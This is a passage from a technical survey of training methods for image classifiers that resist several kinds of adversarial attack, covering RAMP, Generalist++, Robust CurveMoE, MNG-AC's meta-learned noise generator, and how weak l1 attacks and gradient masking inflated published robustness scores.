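The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the model gives class j a probability of pⱼ on the ℓ∞ version and qⱼ on the ℓ1 version, then:

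**loss = worst-attack loss + λ × average of [ the sum over j of pⱼ × ln(pⱼ/qⱼ) ]**

If a two-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.8 under ℓ∞ but only 0.3 under ℓ1, the divergence between the two predictions is 0.53. With λ at 0.5, the value Jiang and Singh use for fine-tuning, the penalty adds 0.27 to a worst-attack loss of 1.20. If the probability under ℓ1 rises to 0.7, the divergence drops to 0.03. The penalty applies only to images that the model classifies correctly under ℓ∞, since copying wrong predictions would spread the error.

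Jiang and Singh compared RAMP with their own runs of E-AT, starting from the same ℓ∞-trained models.

| Dataset and network | Clean: E-AT, RAMP | Union: E-AT, RAMP | Seconds per epoch: E-AT, RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 89.6%, 90.6% | 51.6%, 53.3% | 3,486, 7,258 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 85.3%, 84.3% | 41.6%, 43.3% | 188, 388 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 58.2%, 55.6% | 17.8%, 20.9% | 15,656, 35,038 |
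| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 68.4%, 66.0% | 23.4%, 29.1% | 38,003, 81,279 |

RAMP's union accuracy is 1.7 to 5.7 points higher every time, but it takes about twice as long because it runs two attacks per batch. It also loses more than two points of clean accuracy on ImageNet.

Giving E-AT about twice as many epochs as RAMP makes their compute similar and the comparison fairer. On the ResNet-18, RAMP reached 43.6% union accuracy in five epochs, and E-AT reached 42.8% in ten. With seven epochs of RAMP and 15 of E-AT, the figures were 43.8% and 43.2%. RAMP's lead on this network is therefore less than a point, and E-AT's clean accuracy is over two points higher. RAMP's penalty may also add little on small networks. Without it, RAMP is MAX on two norms, and in three epochs on the ResNet-18, MAX on three norms reached 42.2%, MSD 42.6% and RAMP up to 43.1%.

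RAMP is more useful than E-AT when the budgets are unusual, because it can select a different pair of norms. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, it pairs ℓ2 with ℓ∞, and fine-tuning gave 36.9% union accuracy, against 31.5% for E-AT. But MAX reached 36.6% with the same budget, so nearly all of the gain over E-AT comes from including ℓ2.

For training from scratch, RAMP adds a second step, gradient projection, to bring in useful updates from clean images. In each epoch, it trains one copy of the current model on clean images and another on attacked ones. For each layer, it then compares the two changes in the weights by the cosine of the angle between them, which is positive if they point in broadly the same direction. The layer's new weights are:

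**old weights + ½ × cosine × clean change + ½ × attacked change**

If the cosine is zero or negative, the method drops the change from clean training. With a cosine of 0.2, the layer takes a tenth of that change and half of the change from adversarial training. In a test with ℓ∞ attacks alone, the method raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3% and its clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%. The extra clean training took 6 seconds per epoch, compared with 78 for the adversarial training.

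RAMP's advantage over simpler rules is doubtful when the model is trained from scratch. On the ResNet-18, RAMP reached 44.6% union accuracy against 44.0% for MAX, and both figures vary by more than half a point between runs. On the WideResNet-28-10, RAMP reached 45.8%, which is higher than the 44.0% Jiang and Singh got from their own run of E-AT but lower than the 46.4% for E-AT and 47.4% for MAX that Croce and Hein had reported on that network.

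### A penalty on correlated weights

*S2O*, from March 2026, adds another term to RAMP's loss. The paper starts from a theoretical bound on how much higher a model's error under attack can be on new images than on the training images. The bound treats the trained weights as random variables and is tighter when they are less correlated with one another.

Calculating the correlations between millions of weights would take too much computation, so the method estimates them from the activations that enter the last layer. It computes the covariance matrix of these activations across a batch, inverts it and rescales the result so that every diagonal entry is 1. The penalty is the sum of all the squared entries, so training can reduce it only by moving the off-diagonal entries towards zero. The method does this for both clean and attacked images. With this many approximations, the bound motivates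 the penalty but does not guarantee better robustness.

With RAMP on a ResNet-18, the penalty raised union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, and from 37.1% to 37.5% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. Clean accuracy rose by 0.8 and 0.5 points, respectively. These gains are about as large as the variation between RAMP runs at the usual budgets, so they are weak evidence that the penalty improves multi-attack robustness.

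With a suitable weight, the penalty also helps single-attack training, raising a ResNet-18's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 47.1% to 48.3%. It therefore seems to improve adversarial training in general, rather than specifically reduce the conflict between norms. It added about 20% to the time per epoch in plain adversarial training, and computing it only on attacked images halved that overhead.

### Averaging several specialists

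All of these methods ask one set of weights to serve every attack throughout training. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, instead train separate copies of a network and combine them as they go. (This is a different group from the two led by other Wangs in earlier sections.) One copy might train on ℓ∞ attacks, one on ℓ2 attacks and one on clean images, each with its own learning rate and optimiser. A further copy, the global model, is a running average of their weights. After each batch, it becomes:

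**0.999 × global weights + 0.001 × weighted average of the specialists' weights**

Averaging the weights of two networks can easily produce a useless one, because networks can solve the same task with very different weights. The method keeps the specialists from drifting too far apart by resetting them all to the global model. They train independently for the first 75 of 120 epochs and are then reset every five. When Wang and colleagues reset them every epoch, the specialists had too little time to adapt to their own tasks, and accuracy fell both on clean inputs and under ℓ2 attacks. Resetting every seven epochs was also slightly worse than every five.

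The finished model is the global one, so it is no larger or slower than an ordinary network. Training takes more computation. With ten attack steps, training the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 specialists takes 22 passes per batch in total, the same as AVG with two norms, and adding a clean specialist brings this to 23. Training also requires holding three or four sets of weights in memory.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 from the two-norm version had 86.9% accuracy on clean images, 46.2% under ℓ∞ attacks and 65.1% under ℓ2 attacks. The version with a clean specialist had 88.0%, 43.2% and 63.4%. Wang and colleagues list a "union" score of 55.7% for the two-norm version, but this is the mean of its ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies. Its union accuracy in the usual sense cannot be higher than its ℓ∞ accuracy of 46.2%.

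Wang and colleagues' baselines look weak. The E-AT model in their comparison has 72.7% clean accuracy and 35.0% under ℓ∞ attacks, while Croce and Hein got 81.9% and 43.0% from a similar network. Croce and Hein's MAX model is a more demanding comparison. It had 45.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ and 66.0% under ℓ2, almost the same as the two-norm *Generalist++* model, and it also withstood ℓ1 attacks on 48.6% of images. Wang and colleagues did not train or test on ℓ1. Their method's clear advantage is its clean accuracy, which is 6.5 points higher than MAX's.

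### Keeping the specialists separate

Robust CurveMoE (Zhang and Wang, August 2026) keeps several specialists in the finished model and chooses between them for each image. It is a mixture of experts (MoE), meaning that some layers have several versions, called experts, and a small router picks which one to use.

Training every expert separately would be expensive, so Zhang and Wang train only two specialists in full, one on ℓ1 and one on ℓ∞, and take the experts from a curve between them. If the specialists have weights θ₁ and θ₂, the model at position t on the curve has weights:

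**(1 − t)² × θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) × ω + t² × θ₂**

The curve runs from the ℓ1 specialist at t = 0 to the ℓ∞ specialist at t = 1. Halfway along, the model's weights are a quarter of each specialist's weights plus half of ω, a third set of weights that bends the curve. Training adjusts only ω. For each batch, it picks a random t, attacks the model at that position with MSD, and updates ω to lower the loss. To save compute, it updates only the entries of ω that have the largest squared gradients at the start.

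Every point on the finished curve is a usable model with its own strengths. On CIFAR-100, models near each end were the most robust to attacks in that end's norm, while robustness to ℓ2 attacks peaked at two points in between. Zhang and Wang choose experts for clean images and for the different norms from along the curve. Each expert has its own version of only the layers that most affect robustness, and all the experts share the rest. A final round of training adjusts the experts and the routers.

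Routing gives the attacker a new target, because changing the image can affect which expert the router picks. An ℓ1 attacker may defeat the whole system by steering an image to an expert that is weak against ℓ1. Zhang and Wang therefore exclude any model on the curve whose accuracy under its worst norm is too low, even if it is excellent against another norm, which limits how specialised the experts can be.

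Robust CurveMoE beat the strongest method it was compared with by 2.37 points of union accuracy on CIFAR-100 and by 2.13 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The comparison included MSD and an earlier method that uses a single model from such a curve. The gain requires two complete runs of single-attack training, then the curve training and the final round. The finished model must also store several versions of its most important layers, although each image passes through only one version of each.

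## Training a noise generator by meta-learning

The methods so far train a classifier on images that an attack has altered, sometimes together with clean ones. MNG-AC (Meta Noise Generator with Adversarial Consistency), which Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) present in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, adds a third kind of image, altered by a small second network called the noise generator. Random noise does little for adversarial robustness, so the generator learns to produce noise that helps the classifier resist attacks. The developer discards the generator after training, so the finished classifier is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

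### Meta-learning

Meta-learning means tuning one part of a training process by how well a model learns with it. In a simple case, a developer chooses a learning rate by training a model at several rates, measuring each result on held-out images and keeping the best rate. A noise generator has far too many weights to tune by trial and error, so gradient-based meta-learning instead computes how the loss after training would change if each of the generator's weights changed slightly.

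A well-known version is MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), which tunes a network's starting weights so that it can learn a new task from a few examples. Lee, Nam and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Dropout*, give its objective, which for one training step is:

**minimise over θ: the average over tasks of L_test(θ − α × gradient of L_train(θ))**

The expression in the brackets is the network after one step of size α on a task's training examples. MAML therefore evaluates the starting weights θ by the loss on new examples after this step, regardless of the loss before it. MNG-AC has the same structure, but it tunes the generator's weights instead of the classifier's starting weights and measures the loss on attacked images.

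### The generator

The generator is a convolutional network with four layers of 3×3 kernels, so each layer computes its output at a pixel from the 3×3 patch around that pixel. It uses leaky ReLU activations, and a residual connection adds the input to the output. The network takes the image x together with Gaussian noise z, drawn afresh each time, and returns a change for every pixel value. The noisy image is:

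**x_noisy = x + P(g(z, x))**

Here g is the generator and P is the projection onto the budget of whichever attack type the current batch uses. The generator can adapt the noise to the image because x is part of its input, and it can produce many different changes to the same image because z is random.

The projection has a large effect on the noise. Under ℓ∞, clipping leaves faint noise over the whole image. Under ℓ1, if the raw output far exceeds the budget, the projection sets most entries to zero and leaves noise on only a few pixels. Madaan and colleagues show some of the generated images and say the generator learns features of the different attacks, but the projection alone would produce some of the variety in these images.

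Clipping also limits what the generator can learn. Where the ℓ∞ projection cuts an entry off, a slightly larger or smaller raw output gives the same noisy image, so the gradient for that entry is zero. When implementing the method, it helps to check that the raw output is not far above the budget.

### One training step

Let θ be the classifier's weights, φ the generator's weights, α the learning rate and β the weight of the consistency loss. For each batch of images x with labels y, training goes through six steps, with every loss averaged over the batch:

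1. Draw one attack type at random, as in SAT, and run PGD against the current classifier to get the attacked images x_adv.
2. Draw z and use the current generator to make the noisy images x_noisy, within the same budget.
3. Compute a temporary classifier θ′ by taking one ordinary training step on the noisy images:
**θ′ = θ − α × ∇θ L(θ, x_noisy, y)**
4. Measure the temporary classifier's loss on the attacked images, and change the generator to lower it:
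**φ ← φ − α × ∇φ L(θ′, x_adv, y)**
5. Discard θ′ and make new noisy images with the updated generator.
6. Update the real classifier, starting from θ, on the adversarial loss plus the consistency loss:
**θ ← θ − α × ∇θ [ L(θ, x_adv, y) + β × JS(p_clean, p_adv, p_noisy) ]**

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights in its subscript. The published formula for the sixth step omits both ∇ and the learning rate, evidently by mistake.

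The fourth step is the most likely to go wrong in code. The attacked images do not depend on the generator, so φ affects the loss only through θ′, which depends on the noisy images. A program that overwrites the classifier's weights in the third step loses this dependence. It has to keep the temporary update differentiable, which requires second-order derivatives. Lee and colleagues warn that without these derivatives, the gradient for their own noise generator is always zero.

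By a rough count, these steps require about five more passes through the classifier per batch than SAT. The temporary step takes one, and the generator's gradient takes about two. The final update takes two more than SAT's because it needs predictions for three versions of each image.

MNG-AC departs from ordinary meta-learning in its use of data. MAML trains on one set of examples and measures the loss on another. MNG-AC takes the temporary step and measures the result on the same images, using the same attack type for both. Nothing within a step therefore rewards noise that helps with new images or with other attacks. Any such benefit has to build up over many batches, as the generator meets one attack type after another. (A later method, *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks* (2024), does hold some attacks back during training.)

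The generator also learns to make noise for a kind of training that the real classifier does not undergo. The third step treats the noisy images as labelled training data, but the real update in the sixth step uses them only in the consistency loss.

### The consistency loss

The consistency loss penalises the classifier for giving different predictions for the clean, attacked and noisy versions of one image. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each prediction with the mean of all three:

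**M = (p_clean + p_adv + p_noisy) / 3**

**JS = [ KL(p_clean, M) + KL(p_adv, M) + KL(p_noisy, M) ] / 3**

Each p lists the classifier's probabilities for the classes, and KL is the divergence that RAMP uses in its penalty. JS is zero when the three predictions are identical. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) explain in *AugMix* that when a class is drawn at random from one of the three predictions, JS is the average amount of information the class gives about which prediction it came from. With three predictions, JS is at most ln 3, or about 1.10, whereas the KL divergence between two predictions has no upper limit.

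*AugMix* uses the same loss to make classifiers less sensitive to ordinary image corruptions, such as blur and fog. It compares a clean image with two versions altered by randomly chosen operations, such as rotation. Hendrycks and colleagues found that comparing only two images worked less well and that adding a fourth helped little. MNG-AC replaces one of the altered versions with the attacked image and the other with the noisy one. It gives the loss a weight of 12, the same as in *AugMix*, according to *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021). MNG-AC computes its classification loss on the attacked image, whereas *AugMix* uses the clean one.

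A two-class example shows the effect of this change. The first three columns give the probability of the true class, and the adversarial loss is the cross-entropy on the attacked image.

| Clean | Attacked | Noisy | JS | 12 × JS | Adversarial loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.137 | 1.64 | 1.20 | 2.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

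In the first row, the attack succeeds and the penalty is larger than the classification loss. Raising the attacked prediction to 0.60 lowers both. In the last row, the attacked prediction stays at 0.60, but the classifier is less confident about the clean image, which almost halves the total. No term in the loss directly rewards a correct answer on the clean image, so the classifier can reduce the penalty by moving its clean prediction towards its attacked one. Weighting the consistency loss heavily should therefore lower clean accuracy somewhat.

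RAMP guards against a related problem by applying its penalty only to images that the classifier gets right under ℓ∞ attacks. MNG-AC applies its penalty to every image and relies on the adversarial loss to pull the predictions towards the true label.

### Why one temporary step replaces full training

Ideally, the developer would judge the generator by the classifier that results from a whole training run on its noisy images. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another:

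**minimise over φ: L(θ*(φ), x_adv, y), where θ*(φ) minimises L(θ, x_noisy, y)**

Solving the meta-learning problem exactly would take two nested loops. For every small change to the generator's parameters φ, the developer would have to train the classifier to the end, attack it and work out how φ had affected the result. Even a single run of adversarial training takes a lot of computation.

Madaan and colleagues instead use an approximation from *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018), which learns how much weight to give each training example. That method takes one temporary step in the ordinary training loop, measures the loss on validation images and adjusts the example weights to reduce it. This merges the two loops into one, on the assumption that whatever helps after one step also helps in the long run.

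For a small step, the effect of the noise on the attacked images has a simple form:

**L(θ′, x_adv, y) ≈ L(θ, x_adv, y) − α × (g_noisy · g_adv)**

Here g_noisy and g_adv are the gradients of the loss with respect to the classifier's weights, on the noisy and the attacked images respectively. Their dot product is large when they point the same way, so the generator learns to make images that push the weights in the same direction as training on the attacked images would. The product also grows with the length of g_noisy, so the generator isn't rewarded for noise that has no effect on the classifier's learning.

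The same dot product appears in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022), where a small network learns example weights during adversarial training. An example gains weight if its gradient aligns with the gradient on the validation images. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) identifies the temporary step followed by the real update as the core that these methods share.

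This result also raises doubt about how much the noisy images add in MNG-AC. The real classifier already trains on the attacked images, so it receives g_adv directly in every batch. Noisy images that produce a similar gradient can help only through their variety or the consistency loss.

One-step lookahead also has a known weakness, which is that it gives no credit to noise that would help only after many updates. A 2020 workshop version of the method, also by Madaan, Shin and Hwang, used a longer lookahead. It first updated the real classifier, then copied its weights and trained the copy for several steps on the noisy images and one on the attacked images before adjusting the generator. The 2021 version takes only one step on the noisy images and updates the generator first, so the real classifier benefits from the change within the same batch.

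### The generator's gradient in one dimension

A classifier with a single weight lets us work through the generator's update by hand. Its prediction is w × x, and its loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the label y. The weight starts at w = 1, the clean input is x = 1 and the label is y = 1, so the clean loss is zero. The attack has changed the input to 0.5, where the prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.125. A larger w would help against this attack, but training on the clean input would not raise w, because the clean loss is already at its minimum.

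The generator is just a number φ that it adds to the input, starting at 0. With a step size of 0.1, the temporary weight is:

**w′ = 1 − 0.1 × [(1 + φ) − 1] × (1 + φ) = 1 − 0.1 × φ × (1 + φ)**

The loss on the attacked input is then ½ × (0.5 × w′ − 1)². By the chain rule, its gradient for φ at φ = 0 is the product of two factors:

- If w′ rises slightly, the adversarial loss changes at a rate of (0.5 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.25.
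- If φ rises slightly, w′ changes at a rate of −0.1.

The gradient is therefore −0.25 × −0.1 = 0.025, which is positive, so gradient descent lowers φ. The noisy input drops below 1, the classifier's prediction for it is too low, and the temporary step raises w to correct this.

The next table shows what different amounts of noise would do.

| φ | Noisy input | Loss on the noisy input | w′ | Adversarial loss after the step |
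|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.1250 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.031 | 1.01875 | 0.1204 |
| −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 1.025 | 0.1188 |
| −0.90 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 1.009 | 0.1228 |
| +0.25 | 1.25 | 0.031 | 0.96875 | 0.1329 |

At φ = −0.25, the temporary weight rises to 1.01875 and the adversarial loss falls from 0.125 to about 0.1204. Noise of +0.25 gives the classifier the same loss as −0.25, 0.031, but training on it increases the adversarial loss. Noise of −0.90 raises the classifier's loss far more than −0.25 does, but reduces the adversarial loss by about half as much. A generator trained to raise the classifier's loss would therefore favor −0.90 over −0.25. The MNG-AC generator is trained to produce noise that lowers the adversarial loss once the classifier has learned from it, and in this example −0.50 lowers it most.

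With noise of −0.50, the noisy input equals the attacked one by coincidence. If the attack had moved the input to 0.8 instead, −0.50 would still be the best noise, because it raises w′ the most.

The example also shows how slowly the generator learns. The formulas use the same learning rate for both networks, and with a rate of 0.1 the first update moves φ only from 0 to −0.0025. The rate is applied twice, once in the temporary step and once in the generator's update, so halving it makes the generator learn about four times as slowly.

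### Networks that learn to fool the classifier

Several earlier methods also train a second network alongside the classifier, but most of them reward it for raising the classifier's loss.

The MNG-AC generator takes its basic design from Adversarial Noise Training (ANT), a method that Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, aimed at corruptions such as rain, snow and compression artefacts. ANT solves a min-max problem over noise distributions:

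**minimise over θ, maximise over φ: the average of L(θ, x + g(z), y)**

ANT's generator also has four convolution layers and a residual connection, but it takes only random noise as input, not the image. The kernels are 1×1, so the noise at one pixel does not depend on the noise at any other. ANT then scales the noise to a fixed Euclidean length. A variant with 3×3 kernels in one layer allows small patches of correlated noise, and this helped with snow.

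Rusak and colleagues needed several measures to keep this adversarial training useful. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from saved earlier versions so that the classifier does not forget them. At regular intervals, they also stop training and start a new generator from scratch against the current classifier, which they describe as crucial. MNG-AC has no equivalent measures, perhaps because its two networks are not trained against each other.

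An ANT generator's noise cannot depend on the image, so it cannot reproduce an attack that follows the gradient for that image. Madaan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with ANT, and it had 0.0% accuracy against attacks under all three norms.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, went further and replaced PGD with a learned attacker. (This Jiang is not the one who developed RAMP.) A convolutional network produces the whole ℓ∞ change, and its last layer keeps every entry within the budget. Training adjusts the attacker to raise the classifier's loss and the classifier to lower it. They tried three designs:

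- The naive attacker receives only the image.
- The gradient attacker receives the image and the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels.
- The two-step attacker applies the gradient attacker twice, with a fresh gradient the second time.

Training against the naive attacker produced a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.5% clean accuracy but only 0.01% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD. The other two attackers did much better, as these CIFAR-100 results at a budget of 0.031 show.

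| Attack used in training | Clean | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 62.7% | 23.8% | 22.1% | 1,355 |
| Gradient attacker | 62.2% | 28.7% | 26.7% | 623 |
| Two-step attacker | 61.0% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 825 |

The learned attackers took about half as long as PGD and gave higher robust accuracy, at least against these attacks. One network attacks every image, so it can reuse what the attacks on different images have in common.

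Like the naive attacker, the MNG-AC generator has no access to the classifier's gradient for the image, so it would probably be a poor substitute for an attack. MNG-AC still gets its hard examples by running PGD on every batch. Its generator therefore adds computation, unlike a learned attacker, which saves computation by replacing PGD.

### Noise on internal features

The closest relative of MNG-AC is *Meta Dropout*, which also trains a generator to help the classifier learn, and Sung Ju Hwang is an author of both papers. Lee and colleagues designed it for few-shot learning, where a network has to learn new classes from only one or a few examples of each. They apply the noise to the network's internal features instead of to the pixels. At each layer, the method multiplies every feature by a random factor:

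**factor = ln(1 + exp(μ + e)), where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1**

The generator computes μ from the features of the layer below, so the noise depends on the input. If μ is strongly negative, the factor is close to zero and the feature almost disappears. During meta-training, the network takes five ordinary training steps on a task with this noise applied. The method then updates both the generator and the starting weights to lower the loss on the task's test examples.

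On miniImageNet, with five classes and one example of each, *Meta Dropout* raised MAML's accuracy from 49.6% to 51.9%. Fixed random noise gave 49.4%, and learned noise that ignored the input gave 50.3%. These results support both learning the noise and fitting it to each input, but only for accuracy without attacks.

Lee and colleagues also attacked their few-shot models with PGD. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, *Meta Dropout* improved robustness to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, even though the models were trained without adversarial examples. The gain on miniImageNet was smaller. The result suggested that noise designed to help a network generalise might also protect it against several attack types at once, but the networks tested were small, with four layers. MNG-AC does not depend on this protection, because it also trains on attacked images.

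MNG-AC does not use its generator after training, but *Meta Dropout* still uses its own to perturb the examples of each new task and to supply fixed factors, without the random part, for the test images.

*Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) adds adversarial noise to the hidden layers during training, on the reasoning that these layers also need to resist noise.

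### Settings

Madaan and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, each for 30 epochs on four GPUs. They used SGD with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005. The learning rate rose linearly from 0 to 0.21 over the first 15 epochs, then fell back to 0 over the remaining 15. This schedule makes short adversarial training runs practical. The generator learned mostly in the middle of the run because its progress depends on the square of the learning rate.

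The attack settings differ between the norms.

| Norm | PGD steps in training | Step size | Budget, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Budget, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 0.004 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| ℓ2 | 10 | 0.1 | 128/255 | 80/255 |
| ℓ1 | 20 | 1.0 | 2000/255 | 2000/255 |

The ℓ1 attack runs for twice as many steps as the others in training, and for 100 steps in testing. The ten ℓ∞ steps can together move a pixel by 0.04, slightly more than the CIFAR-10 budget of about 0.031. A pixel that starts near one edge of the allowed range therefore cannot reach the other, which makes the training attack somewhat weak.

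Comparing MNG-AC with other rules requires care over the learning rate, because MAX and MSD were sensitive to it on SVHN. Madaan and colleagues lowered the maximum rate to 0.01 for both. Their published code includes training commands for MNG-AC and SAT, along with trained models for AVG, MAX, MSD and MNG-AC on all three datasets.

The main setting to adjust is β, the weight of the consistency loss. Raising it increased union accuracy by about 5 points on every dataset and lowered clean accuracy by about 3. Madaan and colleagues chose 12 as a compromise and attribute the drop in clean accuracy to the usual trade-off with robustness. The form of the consistency loss probably contributes too, because the classifier can become more consistent by becoming less confident on clean images. A developer who expects few attacks could start with a smaller β and raise it only while the gain in union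 accuracy justifies the drop in clean accuracy.

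## Checking that the measured robustness is real

Measured robust accuracy can be far too high because the attack may search the allowed changes badly, or because the model's gradients may point even a good attack in the wrong direction. Both problems have inflated multi-attack results, mostly under ℓ1 attacks, and both can leave signs in a published table.

### The part of the ℓ1 ball that early attacks missed

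An altered image has to stay within both the attack budget and the pixel range from 0 to 1. The pixel range rarely matters under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 12 changes a few pixel values by a large amount and often reaches the limits of that range.

The ℓ1 attacks of Tramèr and Boneh and of Maini and colleagues first projected the change to the image onto the ℓ1 ball, then clipped the pixel values to the allowed range. Croce and Hein proved that this always gives an allowed image but, under fairly weak conditions, leaves more of the ℓ1 budget unused than necessary.

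For example, an attack has a budget of 0.30 and the original image has three pixel values, (0.95, 0.50, 0.50). After an attack step, the total change is (0.40, 0.30, 0), but the first value can rise by only 0.05 before it reaches the maximum of 1.

| Method | Final change | Budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Project, then clip | (0.05, 0.10, 0) | 0.15 |
| Exact projection | (0.05, 0.25, 0) | 0.30 |

The older method shrinks both entries by 0.20 to meet the budget, and clipping then removes most of what remains of the first. The exact projection takes the lack of room into account from the start. If δᵢ is the change to value i and rᵢ is the room left in that direction, the new size of the change is:

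**max(0, min(|δᵢ| − λ, rᵢ))**

The attack chooses λ so that these sizes add up to the budget, or sets λ to 0 if they already fit. In the example, λ is 0.05. Finding λ takes little more than sorting a list, so the exact projection is about as fast as the old one.

The error is largest when each step changes few values. In a simulation by Croce and Hein, steps that changed fewer than 50 values ended far inside the ball after clipping, while the exact projection kept them on its surface. Tramèr and Boneh's SLIDE attack changes about 31 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at each step.

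### An attack that adjusts its own steps

The limit on pixel values also changes the best step. The attacker pushes the value with the largest gradient as far as it can go, then moves on to the next largest gradient until the budget runs out. Without the limit, the whole step would go into the first value. In a random image, each value can move by half the range on average, so a budget of 12 covers about 25 values. The best number of values to change differs between images, but SLIDE uses the same number for all of them.

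The share of values that SLIDE changes at each step can determine the measured robustness. When Croce and Hein ran SLIDE on an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50, the measured accuracy was 34.0% with a share of 0.1%, 14.2% with 1% and 59.4% with 10%. Their own attack, ℓ1-APGD, reduced accuracy to 8.0% with the same number of steps.

ℓ1-APGD uses the exact projection and adjusts its steps as it runs:

1. Begin with steps that change a fifth of all the values, and a step size equal to the whole budget.
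2. After every 4% of the steps, count the values altered in the best change so far and divide by 1.5. The next steps change that many values.
3. If this number has fallen by 5% or less since the last check, divide the step size by 1.5, but never go below a tenth of the budget.
4. If it has fallen further, return to the full step size and restart from the best change.

The attack therefore explores widely at first and then refines a few pixels. In testing, it also runs the first 30% of its steps with three times the budget and the next 30% with twice the budget, to give the remaining steps a better starting point. Even without this addition, 25 steps of ℓ1-APGD were more effective than 100 steps of the earlier PGD attacks.

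### AutoAttack and the revised scores

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if it withstands all of them. The fixed settings mean that nobody has to tune an attack for each new defence, a job that researchers testing their own defence may not do thoroughly. Croce and Hein extended AutoAttack to ℓ1 with these four attacks:

- ℓ1-APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with five runs of 100 steps.
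- ℓ1-APGD on a loss that compares the scores of different classes and aims for particular wrong ones, also with five runs of 100 steps.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

They then tested published multi-attack models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ1 budget of 12.

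| Training rule | Originally reported | SLIDE, ten restarts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 53.0% | 51.7% | 46.5% |
| AVG | 54.0% | 52.3% | 46.8% |
| MNG-AC | 55.0% | 55.1% | 51.9% |

(The MNG-AC paper gives a smaller budget, but its authors told Croce and Hein that the 55.0% was for a budget of 12.)

SLIDE nearly reproduces the original scores, so most of each drop comes from the stronger attacks, not from a different choice of test images. The drops of 3 to 7 points are larger than the 2.3-point spread in union accuracy among the five training rules in an earlier section. A weak ℓ1 attack can therefore hide or reverse a real difference between methods. MNG-AC still scored highest here, but it used a larger network than the other two methods.

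The correction also lowers the union score. In their later work on fine-tuning, Croce and Hein measured 41.4% union accuracy for the MSD model, compared with the 47.0% that Maini and colleagues had reported.

The accuracy of some single-attack models fell much further. Two ℓ∞ models that used contrastive learning, a kind of training without labels, had reported ℓ1 accuracies of 81.2% and 59.6%, which fell to 15.1% and 7.6% under AutoAttack. The 15.1% figure comes from a retrained copy because the original model was not available.

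Against models with ordinary adversarial training, the two versions of APGD are nearly as strong as the full set of attacks. They alone lower the MNG-AC model's robust accuracy to 51.9%, and adding FAB and Square Attack does not lower it further. Croce and Hein therefore use only the APGD attacks in their multi-norm comparisons. Testing other kinds of defence may require the full set.

### Gradient masking

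Gradient masking occurs when some perturbations within the attack's allowed range would fool the model, but the gradient does not lead to them, so running a gradient-based attack for more steps may not help. One CIFAR-10 model in the same tests used an activation function that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer. FAB lowered its accuracy only from 79.4% to 78.6%, and ℓ1-APGD lowered it to 32.2%. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, lowered it to 20.2%.

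Tramèr and Boneh found a clear case of gradient masking on MNIST and traced it to the threshold filters, described earlier, that ℓ∞ training produces. Slightly brightening a black pixel leaves such a filter's output at zero, so the gradient through the filter is exactly zero.

An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 10 can push about 30 pixels past a threshold of 0.3, but the gradient doesn't show which ones to choose, because the loss stays flat and then jumps.

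Decision-based attacks avoid the problem because they use only the predicted label. They start from an image that the model misclassifies and move it towards the original for as long as the model still misclassifies it. Tramèr and Boneh used two of these attacks, the Pointwise Attack for ℓ1 and the Boundary Attack for ℓ2.

| Training | ℓ1: SLIDE | ℓ1: Pointwise | ℓ2: PGD | ℓ2: Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
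| ℓ∞ | 66.9% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 14.0% |
| ℓ1 | 78.6% | 91.6% | 53.0% | 69.7% |
| ℓ2 | 70.4% | 89.7% | 74.7% | 81.7% |
| All three, AVG | 66.3% | 68.6% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| All three, MAX | 72.1% | 69.6% | 75.7% | 59.7% |

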